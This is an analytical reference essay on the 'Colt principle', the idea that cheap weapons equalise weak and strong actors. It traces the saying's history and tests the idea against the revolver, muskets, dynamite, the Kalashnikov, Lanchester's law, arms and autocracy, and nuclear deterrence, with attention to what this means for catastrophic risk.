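# Equalising weapons and the "Colt principle": cheap technologies, the advantage of the strong, and catastrophic risk

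## What is an equalising weapon, and what does the "Colt principle" claim?

An equalising weapon, or equaliser, is a weapon or other technology that narrows the gap between the harm weak and strong actors can do. The "Colt principle" is the claim that a weapon that is cheap and effective enough makes its holders about equally dangerous, whatever their size or wealth. The name comes from an American saying about Samuel Colt (1814–1862), the manufacturer who made the revolver a mass-market product. Smithsonian Magazine's *a Texas Ranger Walked Into Samuel Colt's Shop* gives the saying as "God created men equal. Colonel Colt made them equal."

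The idea matters to the study of global catastrophes, which are events that gravely harm humanity across the world, up to extinction. For most of the nuclear age, only a few governments could have caused one on purpose. A weapon that put small groups (individuals, or organisations without a state's territory, tax income or army) on the same footing would let far more actors cause one. Whether any weapon does this is an empirical question, and the saying is a poor guide to the answer, partly because "equal" can mean several things.

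### The revolver and the saying

According to a nineteenth-century article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, Colt had predecessors, including the American gunsmith Elisha Collier, who hit on the same principle in 1818, but was the first to invent "a really available repeating pistol". His first company failed in the early 1840s after production defects and poor sales. In January 1847 Captain Samuel Walker of the Texas Rangers ordered 1,000 revolvers, and Colt used the money to set up a factory in Hartford, Connecticut, where machines made interchangeable parts. The gun's attraction was its speed, since a single-shot weapon took about 20 seconds to reload. According to PBS's *Samuel Colt*, a Comanche archer could shoot six arrows in that time.

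People often call Colt's revolvers cheap, which is only roughly right. The 1860 Army model cost $13.75, which American Heritage says "wasn't cheap", because by 1863 Remington was selling essentially the same gun for about $10. A Union private earned $13 a month at the time, so a Colt cost about a month of a soldier's pay. Many people could afford one, but it was not a trivial expense. The US Army also bought the revolvers, and Time recounts that its cavalry used them in massacres of Native Americans, so the gun did not make everyone equal.

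The saying is hard to date. PBS lists it among Colt's own slogans but gives no source or year, and nobody seems to have produced a printing from his lifetime. Many people have repeated a verse, supposedly engraved on an Old West revolver, in which the gun tells its owner to fear no man whatever his size, "And I will equalize". Barry Popik, in *Be not afraid of any man, no matter what his size*, traced the lines to "The Backslider", a magazine story that newspapers carried in October 1931, and found no physical or documentary evidence of such a revolver from the period. In 1946 a Louisiana newspaper said that a gun widely used in the Old West had carried the verse on its handle. A 2006 dictionary of quotations dates the verse to about 1875.

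The earliest dated form of the wording about being made equal is later still. Popik, in *Sam Houston made us free; Sam Colt made us equal*, found that Texas version in a column by the Amarillo newspaperman Gene Howe, which other papers quoted in June 1952. Howe called it one of the earliest sayings in Texas, so it had probably been around for some time. Popik also posted the find to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, adding that most people replace the first half with "God created man" (Bapopik, 2007). No early printing of that more familiar version has surfaced. The saying may well have come from twentieth-century nostalgia about the 1800s.

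"Colt principle" is not an established term in scholarship on weapons or catastrophic risk, and is best treated as a convenient label for an idea much older than Colt. An obvious place to look for its origin is Alexey Turchin's *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), a book on the risks of human extinction in this century, but searches for the book together with Colt's name found no use of the phrase. The saying does appear in informal writing about new technology. *God created men; Sam Altman made them equal*, an undated post on the blog taylor.town, applies it to AI (Altman heads the AI company OpenAI) because weak performers gain more from AI than strong ones do. One example is a 34% rise in productivity among less able call-centre workers. However, narrower gaps in useful output at work are little evidence of narrower gaps in the capacity for harm.

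### From Hobbes to omniviolence

Thomas Hobbes stated the core of the idea in 1651 without mentioning any weapon. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he argued that people are by nature roughly equal, because the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. People who are about equally able to kill, he thought, have about equal hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, mistrust one another, and strike first to be safe. Without a common power over them, they live in a war of everyone against everyone. This equality does not depend on technology, since a weaker person can kill a stronger one in his sleep.

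The idea that guns equalise people was in print before Colt received his American patent for the revolver in 1836. In Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus* (1833–34), a huge Russian smuggler threatens a fictional German professor who is standing alone at the North Cape. The professor draws a pistol and the smuggler withdraws. The professor concludes that the true use of gunpowder is that it "makes all men alike tall". He adds that when two men are both armed, the cooler and cleverer one will kill the other first, and is therefore the taller. The later saying about Colt leaves out this second point. True West's *The Lord made some men big and some men small* (2016) prints a modern version, with no known author, in which Colt makes all men "the same size". That wording is accurate, because the gun removes only the advantage of size and strength, and skill and nerve still matter.

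H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) moves from the scale of Carlyle's two men facing each other to that of a city. It imagines atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one, and says that destruction had become so easy that "any little body of malcontents could use it", since a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. States at war still do most of the bombing in the book. But Wells's worry about what a few people could do to everybody else, rather than whether a weak man could stand up to a strong one, is recognisably the modern one.

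George Orwell turned the idea into something like a law of history in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in the London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945. He thought the newspapers had ignored the most urgent question about the new bomb, which was how hard it was to make. He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple dominant weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic. His best example was the flintlock musket, which was fairly efficient and so simple that people could produce it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle that came after it was more complicated, but it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition.

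People who repeat Orwell's rule tend to drop two of its qualifications. He was writing about the *dominant* weapon of an age, so a cheap weapon that a costlier one outclasses does not count. And a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only while there is no answer to it. He also admitted that there were doubtless exceptions.

Applying this rule in 1945, Orwell expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power in fewer hands. Before Hiroshima, he wrote, there had been a rumour that once physicists split the atom, some lonely lunatic in a laboratory might blow civilisation to pieces. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb took an industrial effort only three or four countries could manage. By Orwell's count, five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three could in 1945, and there might eventually be only two, which would leave each other alone and rule everyone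 else. Had the bomb been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not choose between these outcomes, and the costly bomb frightened him at least as much as a cheap one.

The most recent version of the idea drops Orwell's ambivalence. In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, borrows the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney for a condition in which almost anyone can do mass violence to almost anyone. It is measured by the K/K ratio, the number of killers divided by the number killed, which falls as each attacker becomes able to kill more people. Torres illustrates it with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A one-inch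 drone can carry a gram or two of explosive, enough to pierce a skull, and a large lorry can hold about three million such drones. Three people fill three lorries, give the drones photographs of the kind of target they want, and release roughly ten million of them at New York. If a tenth of the drones find a victim, the three people kill a million, a K/K ratio of 3/1,000,000.

Torres calls that ratio unprecedented, and numerically it is, but the K/K ratio depends on whom one counts as a killer. The bomber that attacked Hiroshima carried a crew of twelve, and the bomb killed at least 70,000 people, a ratio of about 1 to 5,800. This doesn't mean that the atomic bomb made small groups powerful, since the crew depended on a government programme with more than 100,000 workers. Russell's three men also depend on a manufacturer and a great deal of money: at an invented price of $10 per armed drone,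 ten million would cost $100 million. An attack with a low K/K ratio needs few people to carry it out, but it may still be beyond the reach of a small group.

### A definition by entry cost and saturation

None of these writers defines the claim exactly, so what follows is this reference's own analysis and not a standard definition from the literature.

Let r be a crude single measure of an actor's resources, including money, skilled people, materials and organisation. Let D(r) be the most harm an actor with resources r can do, given the defences that exist at the time. Two features of D determine whether a weapon equalises. The entry threshold is the level of resources an actor needs to use the weapon at all, and the saturation point is the level beyond which more resources add little to the harm. A weapon equalises when weak actors can meet the entry threshold and D saturates soon after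 it. The ratio D(strong)/D(weak) then approaches 1.

Suppose a weak actor has $20,000 to spend and a strong one has $20 million.

- If a weapon costs $10,000 to use at all, and spending beyond $15,000 adds nothing, both actors can do the same harm. The ratio is 1. This is the Colt principle in its pure form.
- If it costs $1 million to use at all, the weak actor can do nothing with it and the strong actor can do everything. The weapon widens the gap, as Orwell expected the atomic bomb to do.
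- If it costs $10,000 to get started and every further $10,000 buys the same harm again, the weak actor can do 2 units of harm and the strong one 2,000. The ratio is 1,000, the same as the ratio of their budgets.

The last case, a cheap weapon that doesn't equalise anything, is the easiest to overlook. The revolver itself is an example once organisations are considered. For one gunman it saturates almost at once, since a second pistol adds little to the first, but an employer who can hire a thousand gunmen can do about a thousand times the harm. So Colt's gun may have equalised two people in a street, but it did not equalise a person and an army. Russell makes the same point in the Nautilus essay: "millions of guns don't matter unless you have a million soldiers". His drones remove the need for soldiers, but they don't saturate, at least until no victims are left, because whoever can pay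 for more drones can kill more people. Real saturation requires something else, such as a weapon that spreads by itself after release, so that a second release adds little to the first, or a target so limited that one attack can destroy it.

D also has to cover everything an actor has, not just the new weapon. A state facing a well-armed small group still has its aircraft and missiles. The ratio therefore comes near 1 only if the cheap weapon, at its ceiling, does about as much harm as the worst the state can do by any means, which is a much stricter condition than being cheap and deadly. D should also reflect Orwell's proviso that there is no answer to the weapon. A defence reduces the harm that weak actors can do, and strong actors may be able to buy their way around it while the weak cannot.

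Even a correct ratio measures only how the capacity for harm is distributed, not how much of it there is. For example, a toy world might have 1,000 weak actors and 5 strong ones, with harm measured in arbitrary units.

| | Harm each weak actor can do | Harm each strong actor can do | Ratio, strong to weak | Capacity for harm, all actors together | Actors able to do 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
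| Starting point | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 51,000 | 5 |
| A cheap new weapon spreads | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 5,100,000 | 1,005 |
| The strong disarm instead | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,500 | 0 |

The ratio falls steeply in both of the lower rows. With the new weapon, total capacity rises a hundredfold, while the strong double their own power and remain four times as dangerous as the weak. Disarmament cuts total capacity by 97%. Knowing only that a technology "narrows the gap" is therefore not enough to tell whether the world has become more or less dangerous.

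For catastrophic risk the last column is the one to watch: how many actors can do harm above some fixed threshold. The answer depends heavily on where the threshold sits. Put it at 15,000 units, and the cheap new weapon lifts the five strong actors over it and not one of the weak, despite a ratio of only 4. Near-equality with a great power is therefore compatible with small groups being unable to cause a catastrophe. The reverse can happen as well. If the strong could do a million units and the weak 20,000, the ratio would be 50, which nobody would call equal, and every weak actor would be over the line. (These are capacities, of course. How many of the thousand would ever want to use theirs is a different question.)

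### Three claims behind one saying

Writers on equalising weapons often move between three claims without marking the change.

Hobbes, Carlyle and the Colt saying are all about the claim that *anyone can kill anyone*. This claim concerns pairs of people, and it is largely true. If Hobbes was right, it was already true in 1651, when people had knives and poison but no revolvers, so a new weapon makes killing quicker, surer or possible from further away, but does not create the basic vulnerability. The claim also implies nothing about scale. A world in which every person can kill any other is dangerous, but killing a million people that way still takes a very large number of killers.

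*Weak parties can win against strong ones.* Orwell makes this claim when he writes that Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for independence with smuggled rifles, sometimes successfully. Winning here means that the stronger side gives up something it wanted, which depends on how much each side values the aim, on terrain and morale, and on what an occupation costs per year. Doing harm is a separate matter, because a weak party can win while doing far less damage than it suffers, or do terrible damage and win nothing, like an assassin who kills a king but gets no closer to the throne. Orwell also combined two versions of the claim, small states against great ones and individuals against their own state, and a weapon could easily help with one and not the other. For example, a rifle that a small country can manufacture is of no use to dissidents if the country's police control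 the factory.

*Small groups can cause a global catastrophe.* This claim is about whether a group with modest means can do harm above an absolute threshold, regardless of how it compares with the strong. The threshold is vastly higher than any in the other two claims. Orwell's lonely lunatic would meet it, but Wells's malcontents, whose handbag bombs could wreck half a city, would do so only if there were a great many of them or their attack set off a wider war.

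The Nautilus essay shows how easily a writer can move from one claim to another. It opens with a scenario from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*, in which a man in Nigeria tricks women and teenage girls into downloading malware and then blackmails them. The real culprit lived in California and was caught by the FBI; the scenario places him abroad because he might then have got away with it. A few lines later, the essay turns to three men killing a million New Yorkers. Technology extends individuals' reach in both cases, but the blackmail case supports only a version of the first claim, that anyone can harm anyone at a distance. No number of such cases would establish the third claim. Torres does acknowledge that the new tools may empower people less than expected, or that defensive technology may stay ahead of offensive technology.

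One of these claims can be true when another is false. Guerrillas with rifles may drive out an empire without endangering anyone outside their own country. A sect with a sufficiently contagious pathogen might kill millions without winning anything or surviving its own attack. Only the claim about small groups bears directly on catastrophic risk. The other two may bear on it indirectly, and Torres sketches one such link that goes back to Hobbes: people accept a state's authority in return for protection, so if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, states can't provide that protection and order breaks down. That argument needs extra premises, because states have never protected everybody from murder, yet they have long survived in a world where the weakest could kill the strongest.

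## Did cheap guns and explosives make people more equal?

Cheap weapons have often shifted power, but they have seldom helped the weak in general against the strong. The revolver, the musket, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle each helped one particular group against another. The group that gained most usually already had officers, money and a steady supply of ammunition, and was quite often a state.

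### The revolver on the Texas frontier

The revolver's first notable success was against the Comanche, where it made up for the Texas Rangers' weakness in mounted combat. According to Robenalt's *The Battle of Walker's Creek and the Colt Paterson Revolver*, Rangers on foot could hold off the Comanche with coordinated volleys, some men firing while others reloaded. On horseback they were at a clear disadvantage, because reloading a rifle was even slower in the saddle than on the ground, and the Comanche archers kept shooting in the meantime.

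The Rangers got their Colt revolvers from the Texas government rather than buying them as consumers. The East Texas Historical Association's *The Weapon That Changed A Frontier* (2026) reports that Colt sold 160 of his early revolvers to the navy of the Republic of Texas, then an independent country, after the US navy and war departments had rejected the gun as impractical. The San Antonio Report puts the purchase at 180 guns and dates it to 1839. When Texas retired its navy in 1844, President Sam Houston let Captain Jack Hays take the revolvers for his Rangers.

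On 8 June 1844 Hays and fourteen other Rangers fought a much larger Comanche party at Walker's Creek. Each Ranger had two five-shot revolvers and, according to Texas Escapes, an extra cylinder for each. Each man could therefore fire 20 shots before he had to load loose powder and ball, and the company could fire 300. True West reports that 30 of 80 Comanche and 2 Rangers died, while Wieland (2021) reports that 20 of 75 Comanche and 1 Ranger died. The accounts agree that the Rangers won, but the numbers presumably come from the Rangers' side and deserve some suspicion.

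The 15 Rangers who beat 75 or 80 Comanche were outnumbered in that battle, but their side had far more people. Texas joined the United States the following year, and settlers and soldiers kept coming. The Rangers' revolvers came from a New Jersey factory through a government purchase, and a Comanche who captured one still needed percussion caps from the same industrial economy. Epidemics, the slaughter of the bison and army campaigns probably did far more than any pistol to defeat the Comanche, whose last free bands surrendered in 1875. But a weapon that equalises two riders can still make their peoples less equal, as the revolver did by taking away one of the few advantages that the weaker nation had.

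### Gunpowder, Adam Smith and the mass army

Writers have explained political orders by their weapons since antiquity. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) cites Aristotle, who linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy. Orwell's rule and his praise of the musket belong to the same tradition.

Adam Smith had considered the same weapon in 1776 and come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* he stressed that a musket costs more than a javelin or a bow, and that cannon are heavier and more expensive than the catapults they replaced. He argued that modern war therefore favours "the nation which can best afford that expence", reversing the ancient pattern in which rich nations struggled to defend themselves against poor and warlike ones. Smith thought this was good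 for civilisation, even though firearms seemed harmful at first sight.

Smith also accepted something very like the Colt principle for individuals, sixty years before Colt's patent. He wrote that firearms bring the awkward man closer to the skilful one than he had ever been, though not level with him. Battles then depend on regularity, order and prompt obedience, which soldiers learn by practising in large bodies. Firearms can therefore widen the differences between armies, because drill, pay and supply matter more once strength and swordsmanship matter less. Governments are much better placed than villages to provide all three.

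Smith and Orwell disagree less than they seem to, because they compared different parties. Smith compared rich nations with poor ones, while Orwell was mostly thinking of a population facing its own rulers or a foreign empire. Orwell also wrote about the musket alone, whereas Smith considered it together with cannon and a standing army.

For the first few centuries of gunpowder, Smith's version fits better. Pikemen and longbowmen were already beating armoured knights before handguns were much use, so the musket was only partly responsible for the knight's decline. Cannon had a greater effect on politics. Hariri and Wingender cite the sociologist Michael Mann's argument that early artillery made the medieval castle obsolete and so strengthened the Crown against feudal lords. Few of the barons who could afford a castle could also afford a siege train, so the king gained most from the knight's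 fall, and it is hard to see what the peasant gained. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, Eloranta and Hoffman count fiscal innovation and growing state capacity as a key part of how Europeans gained their comparative advantage in violence.

Money could even make up for a shortage of people, because governments could use foreign troops. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) reports an estimate that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch Republic's forces in the seventeenth century. They made up over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. A small country with enough money could field an army as large as a populous country's, which was a kind of equalisation between governments rather than between people.

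Orwell's case is stronger for the nineteenth-century rifle. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and that mass conscription pushed governments to grant political rights because they needed millions of people to serve willingly. On this view, the rifle made people more equal indirectly, by making the state depend on its soldiers rather than by enabling them to shoot its officials.

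Onorato and colleagues tested what made the mass army possible. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed the 443 country-years in which one of them was at war. In their first regression, they compared each country with itself over time to test for jumps in army size at three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution introduced the idea of the nation in arms; 1859, when railways were first used in a major way in a war; and 1970, around the arrival of effective cruise missiles.

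| Date | Change in average army size | Change in share of population under arms |
|---|---|---|
| After 1789 | About 24,000 smaller, well within the margin of error | No clear change |
| After 1859 | About 2 million larger | About 2 percentage points higher |
| After 1970 | Large fall | Fall of about the same size as the earlier rise |

The share of people under arms rose greatly after 1859. Among eighteenth-century great powers at war, it averaged only 1.6%. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers could not bring enough food to the front and foraging soon stripped the countryside. In a second set of regressions, countries with more kilometres of track mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

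The 1859 date is limited evidence, though. The average share under arms was only 1.7% in the nineteenth century and reached 3.4% in the twentieth, mainly because of the two world wars. A variable that switches on in 1859 and stays on will also pick up the effect of 1914. The evidence on track length is more persuasive, partly because governments, with a few exceptions, did not build extra track in anticipation of war. The evidence on missiles is weaker, since the great powers fought few wars after 1970.

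If the railway result is even roughly right, it weakens the link between cheap rifles and popular power. Turning a million riflemen into an army took a railway network and telegraph lines, which were among the most expensive things that nineteenth-century societies built, and which rebels could not carry off. The soldiers' bargaining power was also temporary. Once governments could deliver explosives accurately from a distance, they needed fewer soldiers, and conscripts lost whatever leverage conscription had given them.

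### Dynamite and the anarchists

Dynamite looks like a better candidate. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for blasting rock, so it spread through mines and building sites instead of arsenals. In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin treats it as an early example of an "open" technology, one that private buyers can get and use in ways its makers never intended. Small groups tend to adopt such technologies when they are cheap, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide, as dynamite was.

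Albert Parsons, who edited the anarchist labour paper *The Alarm* in Chicago, gave the plainest statement of the Colt principle from this period while on trial for his life. In October 1886 he told the court, in the speech printed as *Address of Albert R. Parsons*: "Dynamite is the diffusion of power. It is democratic; it makes everybody equal." On 4 May somebody had thrown a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' meeting in the Haymarket, and seven policemen died of the bomb and the shooting that followed. A jury convicted Parsons and seven other anarchists, although nobody had identified the thrower.

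His argument started from prices. A Winchester rifle cost $18, more than two weeks' pay at his own salary of $8 a week, and workers facing a regiment with a thousand such rifles could not afford to match it. Organising an army took as much capital as organising an industry or building railways. But he had heard that a dynamite bomb cost six cents, a 300th of the price of the rifle, and anybody could make one. He concluded that police, militia and Pinkertons (private detectives whom employers hired against strikers) were "absolutely worthless" against dynamite. He thought dynamite would end both war and oppression, because war would no longer be safe for the people who started it.

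Parsons saw dynamite as a successor to gunpowder, which he said had taken power from the nobility and the king. He was right about the nobility but mostly wrong about the king. He said he had never owned or used dynamite. He based his hopes for it on a report by General Philip Sheridan, the commander of the US Army, who had warned that people could carry enough in their pockets to destroy whole cities.

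The prices may have been right, but they don't support the conclusion about the police. A bomb can kill people by surprise, but it can't hold a street, protect a picket line or get anyone out of prison, and the militia can do the equivalent of all three. Perhaps anybody could make a bomb, but not a reliable one. In 1894 the French anarchist Martial Bourdin blew himself up near the Greenwich observatory, and other bombers were also victims of their own bombs.

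The toll was correspondingly small. The historian Richard Bach Jensen has estimated that anarchist attacks outside Russia killed about 150 people and injured some 460 between 1880 and 1914. The French army killed around 6,000 people, by one of the lower modern estimates, in the single week in May 1871 when it crushed the Paris Commune. That is about 40 times Jensen's figure for deaths from 35 years of anarchist attacks.

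Russia had far more of this violence. Anna Geifman, in *Thou Shalt Kill* (1993), puts the number of dead and wounded at more than 9,000 from 1905 to 1907 alone. But several organised parties were involved in a mass revolt in those years, and revolvers, as well as bombs, caused many of the casualties.

The attackers could kill rulers, but they hardly needed dynamite to do it. Bombs killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, but anarchists killed President Carnot of France with a knife in 1894 and Empress Elisabeth of Austria with a sharpened file in 1898. Others shot dead the prime minister of Spain in 1897, King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley in 1901. Hobbes's equality, in which the weakest can kill the strongest, required no more than a workshop file. In Sarajevo in 1914, the first assassin's bomb failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and a second man shot him with a pistol. The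 armies of the great powers killed millions in the war that followed, so a small group had perhaps started something that only states could carry out.

The political results were poor by the attackers' own standards. On the day he died, Alexander II had approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on legislation. His son dropped it and gave the police emergency powers. In Chicago, according to Spartacus Educational's *Haymarket Bombing*, the judge told the jury that they could convict if the defendants' speeches and articles had contributed to the bombing. The state hanged Parsons and three others in November 1887. His widow, Lucy Parsons, published *Famous Speeches of the Eight Chicago Anarchists*, which included the judgement that the American labour movement "was also strangled" with them. Others might date the decline differently, but McKean's *A Fury for Justice* also describes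 brutal suppression after Haymarket, and quotes Lucy Parsons in 1934 calling anarchism "a dead issue in American life".

Dynamite stayed cheap, but governments adapted with fairly ordinary laws and police work. After Irish republicans began bombing British cities, Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day in 1883, making it a serious crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances. London's police set up a special branch that year. France restricted anarchist publications and associations in 1893 and 1894. Delegates from 21 European countries met in Rome in 1898 to discuss anarchism. They agreed on few binding rules, but their police forces began to exchange more information. The United States barred anarchist immigrants in 1903. Some of these measures were unjust, and it is hard to say how much each one helped, because unions and elections were also giving workers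 better ways to get what they wanted.

### The Kalashnikov and Lanchester's square law

The Kalashnikov is now the weapon most often described the way Parsons described dynamite. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the automatic rifle for the Soviet army, which adopted it in 1949. It is simple, works even when dirty or neglected, and takes little training to fire. Common estimates put the number made, including variants and copies, at 70 to 100 million. Cronin places it beside dynamite in her history because it let insurgents with little schooling put out as much fire as regular infantry.

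But it spread quite differently from dynamite. State factories in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries made most of these rifles, and governments gave or sold them to other governments and to the rebels they favoured. Rebels with a foreign patron could arm themselves quickly, while those without one had to capture rifles or find a smuggler. The government forces they fought often carried the same weapon.

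Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester used a simple model to work out whether a small force is the equal of a large one when everyone has a gun. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on the two sides. In the model, every fighter can see and shoot at any enemy, and each puts k enemies out of action per minute. Side A then loses kB fighters a minute, and side B loses kA. Dividing the first rate by the second gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight.

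If 1,000 fighters face 500 with identical rifles, the constant is 1,000² − 500² = 750,000. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has √750,000, or about 866. It has lost about 134 people and killed 500, even though all the fighters were equally dangerous.

This is because the larger side puts out twice as much fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many people. To make up for being outnumbered two to one, the smaller side needs weapons four times as effective. The smaller side does better in hand-to-hand fighting. If fighters can only meet in single combat, equal opponents die one for one, and the 1,000 finish with 500 left instead of 866. Cheap, accurate firearms therefore give the larger side a greater advantage than swords did. Smith came close to this conclusion without the mathematics.

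| How 1,000 fight 500 | Who is left at the end |
|---|---|
| Single combats between equals | 500 of the larger side |
| Aimed fire, equal weapons, everyone fighting at once | 866 of the larger side |
| Aimed fire, smaller side's weapons four times as effective | Nobody on either side |
| Aimed fire, equal weapons, the 500 attack ten separate posts of 100 in turn | 387 of the smaller side |

The last row shows the insurgent's answer, which is to attack the posts one at a time. The attackers have √(500² − 100²), or 490, men left after the first fight and √150,000, or 387, after the tenth. (This assumes that no post comes to help another, which radios and helicopters make less likely.) Ambushers also gain from being hidden. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman worked out a version of the model in which hidden guerrillas aim at soldiers who can only fire blindly into the area around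 them. Small numbers then protect the guerrillas, because most of the bullets hit nobody. In both cases the small force needs rifles, but the enemy has them too, so it wins through information, mobility and discipline.

Lanchester's law describes an idealised fight, and attempts to fit it to real battles have had mixed results. It leaves out surprise, cover and fear, which account for much of what a new weapon achieves when it is first used. At Walker's Creek, for example, 15 Rangers fought 75 Comanche. Under the law, each Ranger would have needed to be 25 times as effective as each Comanche just to draw, and their revolvers can hardly have been that much better than the bows of skilled archers. But the Comanche had no reason to expect twenty shots from each Ranger, and like most fighters, they withdrew long before the last of them fell.

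The history of insurgency also suggests that the Kalashnikov was not the main reason rebels became harder to defeat. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states routinely beat rebels in the nineteenth century but did much worse in the twentieth. They date the change to after the First World War, about three decades before the Soviet army adopted the rifle, and attribute it mainly to mechanised armies losing touch with the local population. The Kalashnikov doesn't seem to have started the trend, though it probably made a weapons shortage less likely to end a rebellion.

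### Modern arms and revolt against autocrats

The evidence on how modern weapons have shifted power between rulers and their subjects is more systematic, and most of it suggests that the weapons have helped rulers. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010 to test whether better-armed autocracies were less likely to become democracies. Popular uprisings contributed to about two in three successful transitions to democracy in that period, so a ruler's ability to put them down ought to matter.

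A ruler who fears revolt may buy more weapons, so simply comparing well-armed and badly armed autocracies would be misleading. The study therefore predicts each country's arsenal from the weapons other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries more weight. This assumes that a neighbour's new rifles make a government more likely to get them too, but do not otherwise affect whether the country democratises.

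According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), the yearly chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the autocracies with the most advanced arms than in those with the least advanced. If the yearly chance were a hypothetical 2.5% in the autocracies with the least advanced arms and 1.2% in those with the most advanced, about 72% of the first group and 45% of the second would become democracies within fifty years.

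A replication by Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, largely upheld the main result. It changed little when they gave old weapons less weight, or when they left out one country, decade or region at a time, though some estimates became less statistically secure. They found weaker support for the assumption about neighbours. When they compared the real data with 1,000 random reshufflings, the predicted arsenals appeared to be related to income, trade and war, any of which could affect democracy directly. They used a shortcut for this test to save computing time, so it isn't decisive. Still, the link between advanced arms and durable autocracy is better established than the claim that the arms make autocracies last.

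The study's data also cover only weapons that a country's army or police had adopted, not those its citizens owned, so they can't show whether a well-armed population restrains its government. They do show the weapons a citizen with a rifle would face. In the 2025 version, seven of the 29 technologies are small arms, one of them the assault rifle, a class that includes the Kalashnikov. The other 22 are machine guns, artillery, tanks, aircraft, helicopters and armed drones. By Orwell's standard, the rifle stopped being a democratic weapon when other weapons became dominant.

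Cheap arms have also strengthened poor states against their own citizens, while narrowing the gap between those states and rich ones. In nineteenth-century Europe, governments that wanted modern armies had to tax and conscript their people, who often demanded the vote in return. Today a poor autocracy can import weapons only a few decades old, even if it is by some measures less developed than Western Europe was two hundred years ago. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* argues that the ruler of such a state does not "have the same need" to build an effective bureaucracy or offer representation.

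Organised users keep coming out ahead partly because they adopt new technologies quickly. Hariri and Wingender point out that a single body usually decides for a whole army. Russia chose a new magazine rifle in 1891, and within five years it had made two million and equipped every soldier. Britain's navy began covering its hulls in copper in 1779 and had finished by 1786, when just 3% of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's had copper on theirs. A cheap technology is available to everybody, but an organisation can buy it in bulk, train people to use it and replace what breaks.

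Dynamite is the partial exception, since the bombers used it more effectively than armies did, but even they gained more notoriety than power. The historical record supports a fairly modest version of the Colt principle, in which cheap weapons have made particular people more dangerous to particular others and have usually helped most where an organisation already existed to use them. No small group in these four cases acquired anything like a state's capacity for harm.

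## Can a weaker state or armed group now hold off a stronger one?

Nuclear weapons have let a few weaker states hold off stronger ones, because even a small arsenal can threaten more damage than a conquest is worth. Cheap drones have had a smaller effect, helping weaker states and a few large armed groups make a stronger enemy's campaign slow and expensive. This advantage shrinks once the stronger side builds drones too.

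### The equalising power of the atom

In October 1945, Orwell expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three giant states ruling everyone else. That same month, the French admiral Raoul Castex published an article suggesting that the bomb could instead help weaker states resist stronger ones. According to Theatrum Belli's *29 juin 1911 : Naissance du général Pierre Marie GALLOIS*, the air force general Pierre Marie Gallois regarded Castex as the true forerunner of "deterrence of the strong by the weak". Gallois campaigned for the idea under the name *pouvoir égalisateur de l'atome*, the equalising power of the atom. In 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine called him the chief architect of the French nuclear force.

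Gallois (1960), in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire*, argued that with the right precautions there need no longer be strong nations and weak ones. Before 1945 each soldier, tank or aircraft could destroy only a limited amount, so the side with more of them usually won, but a nuclear warhead removes the need for numbers. His example was Denmark, which had never been able to defend itself against Germany. If Denmark had one submarine with nuclear missiles, an invader would have to risk half a dozen large cities for the coast of Jutland. By the same reasoning, Britain's 150 bombers, 60 missiles and 4 divisions could balance a Soviet bloc with 1,300 strategic bombers and 250 divisions, because the bloc's larger forces could not stop 20 or 30 Russian cities from burning.

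Gallois acknowledged that retaliation would be a kind of suicide for Denmark, and that its government might prefer to surrender. But he doubted that any aggressor would risk losing several cities on the assumption that Denmark would not retaliate.

The number of cities a defender must threaten to deter an attack depends heavily on that guess. Let V be the value of the conquest to the attacker, n the number of the attacker's cities the defender can still destroy after a first strike, c the value the attacker places on each city, and p the chance that the defender retaliates. A calculating attacker does not attack if p × n × c is greater than V. Suppose V is 100 and c is 50. If the chance of retaliation is one in two, the defender needs to threaten more than 4 cities. If it is one in ten, the defender needs to threaten more than 20, and if it is one in a hundred, more than 200, which is more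 large cities than almost any country has.

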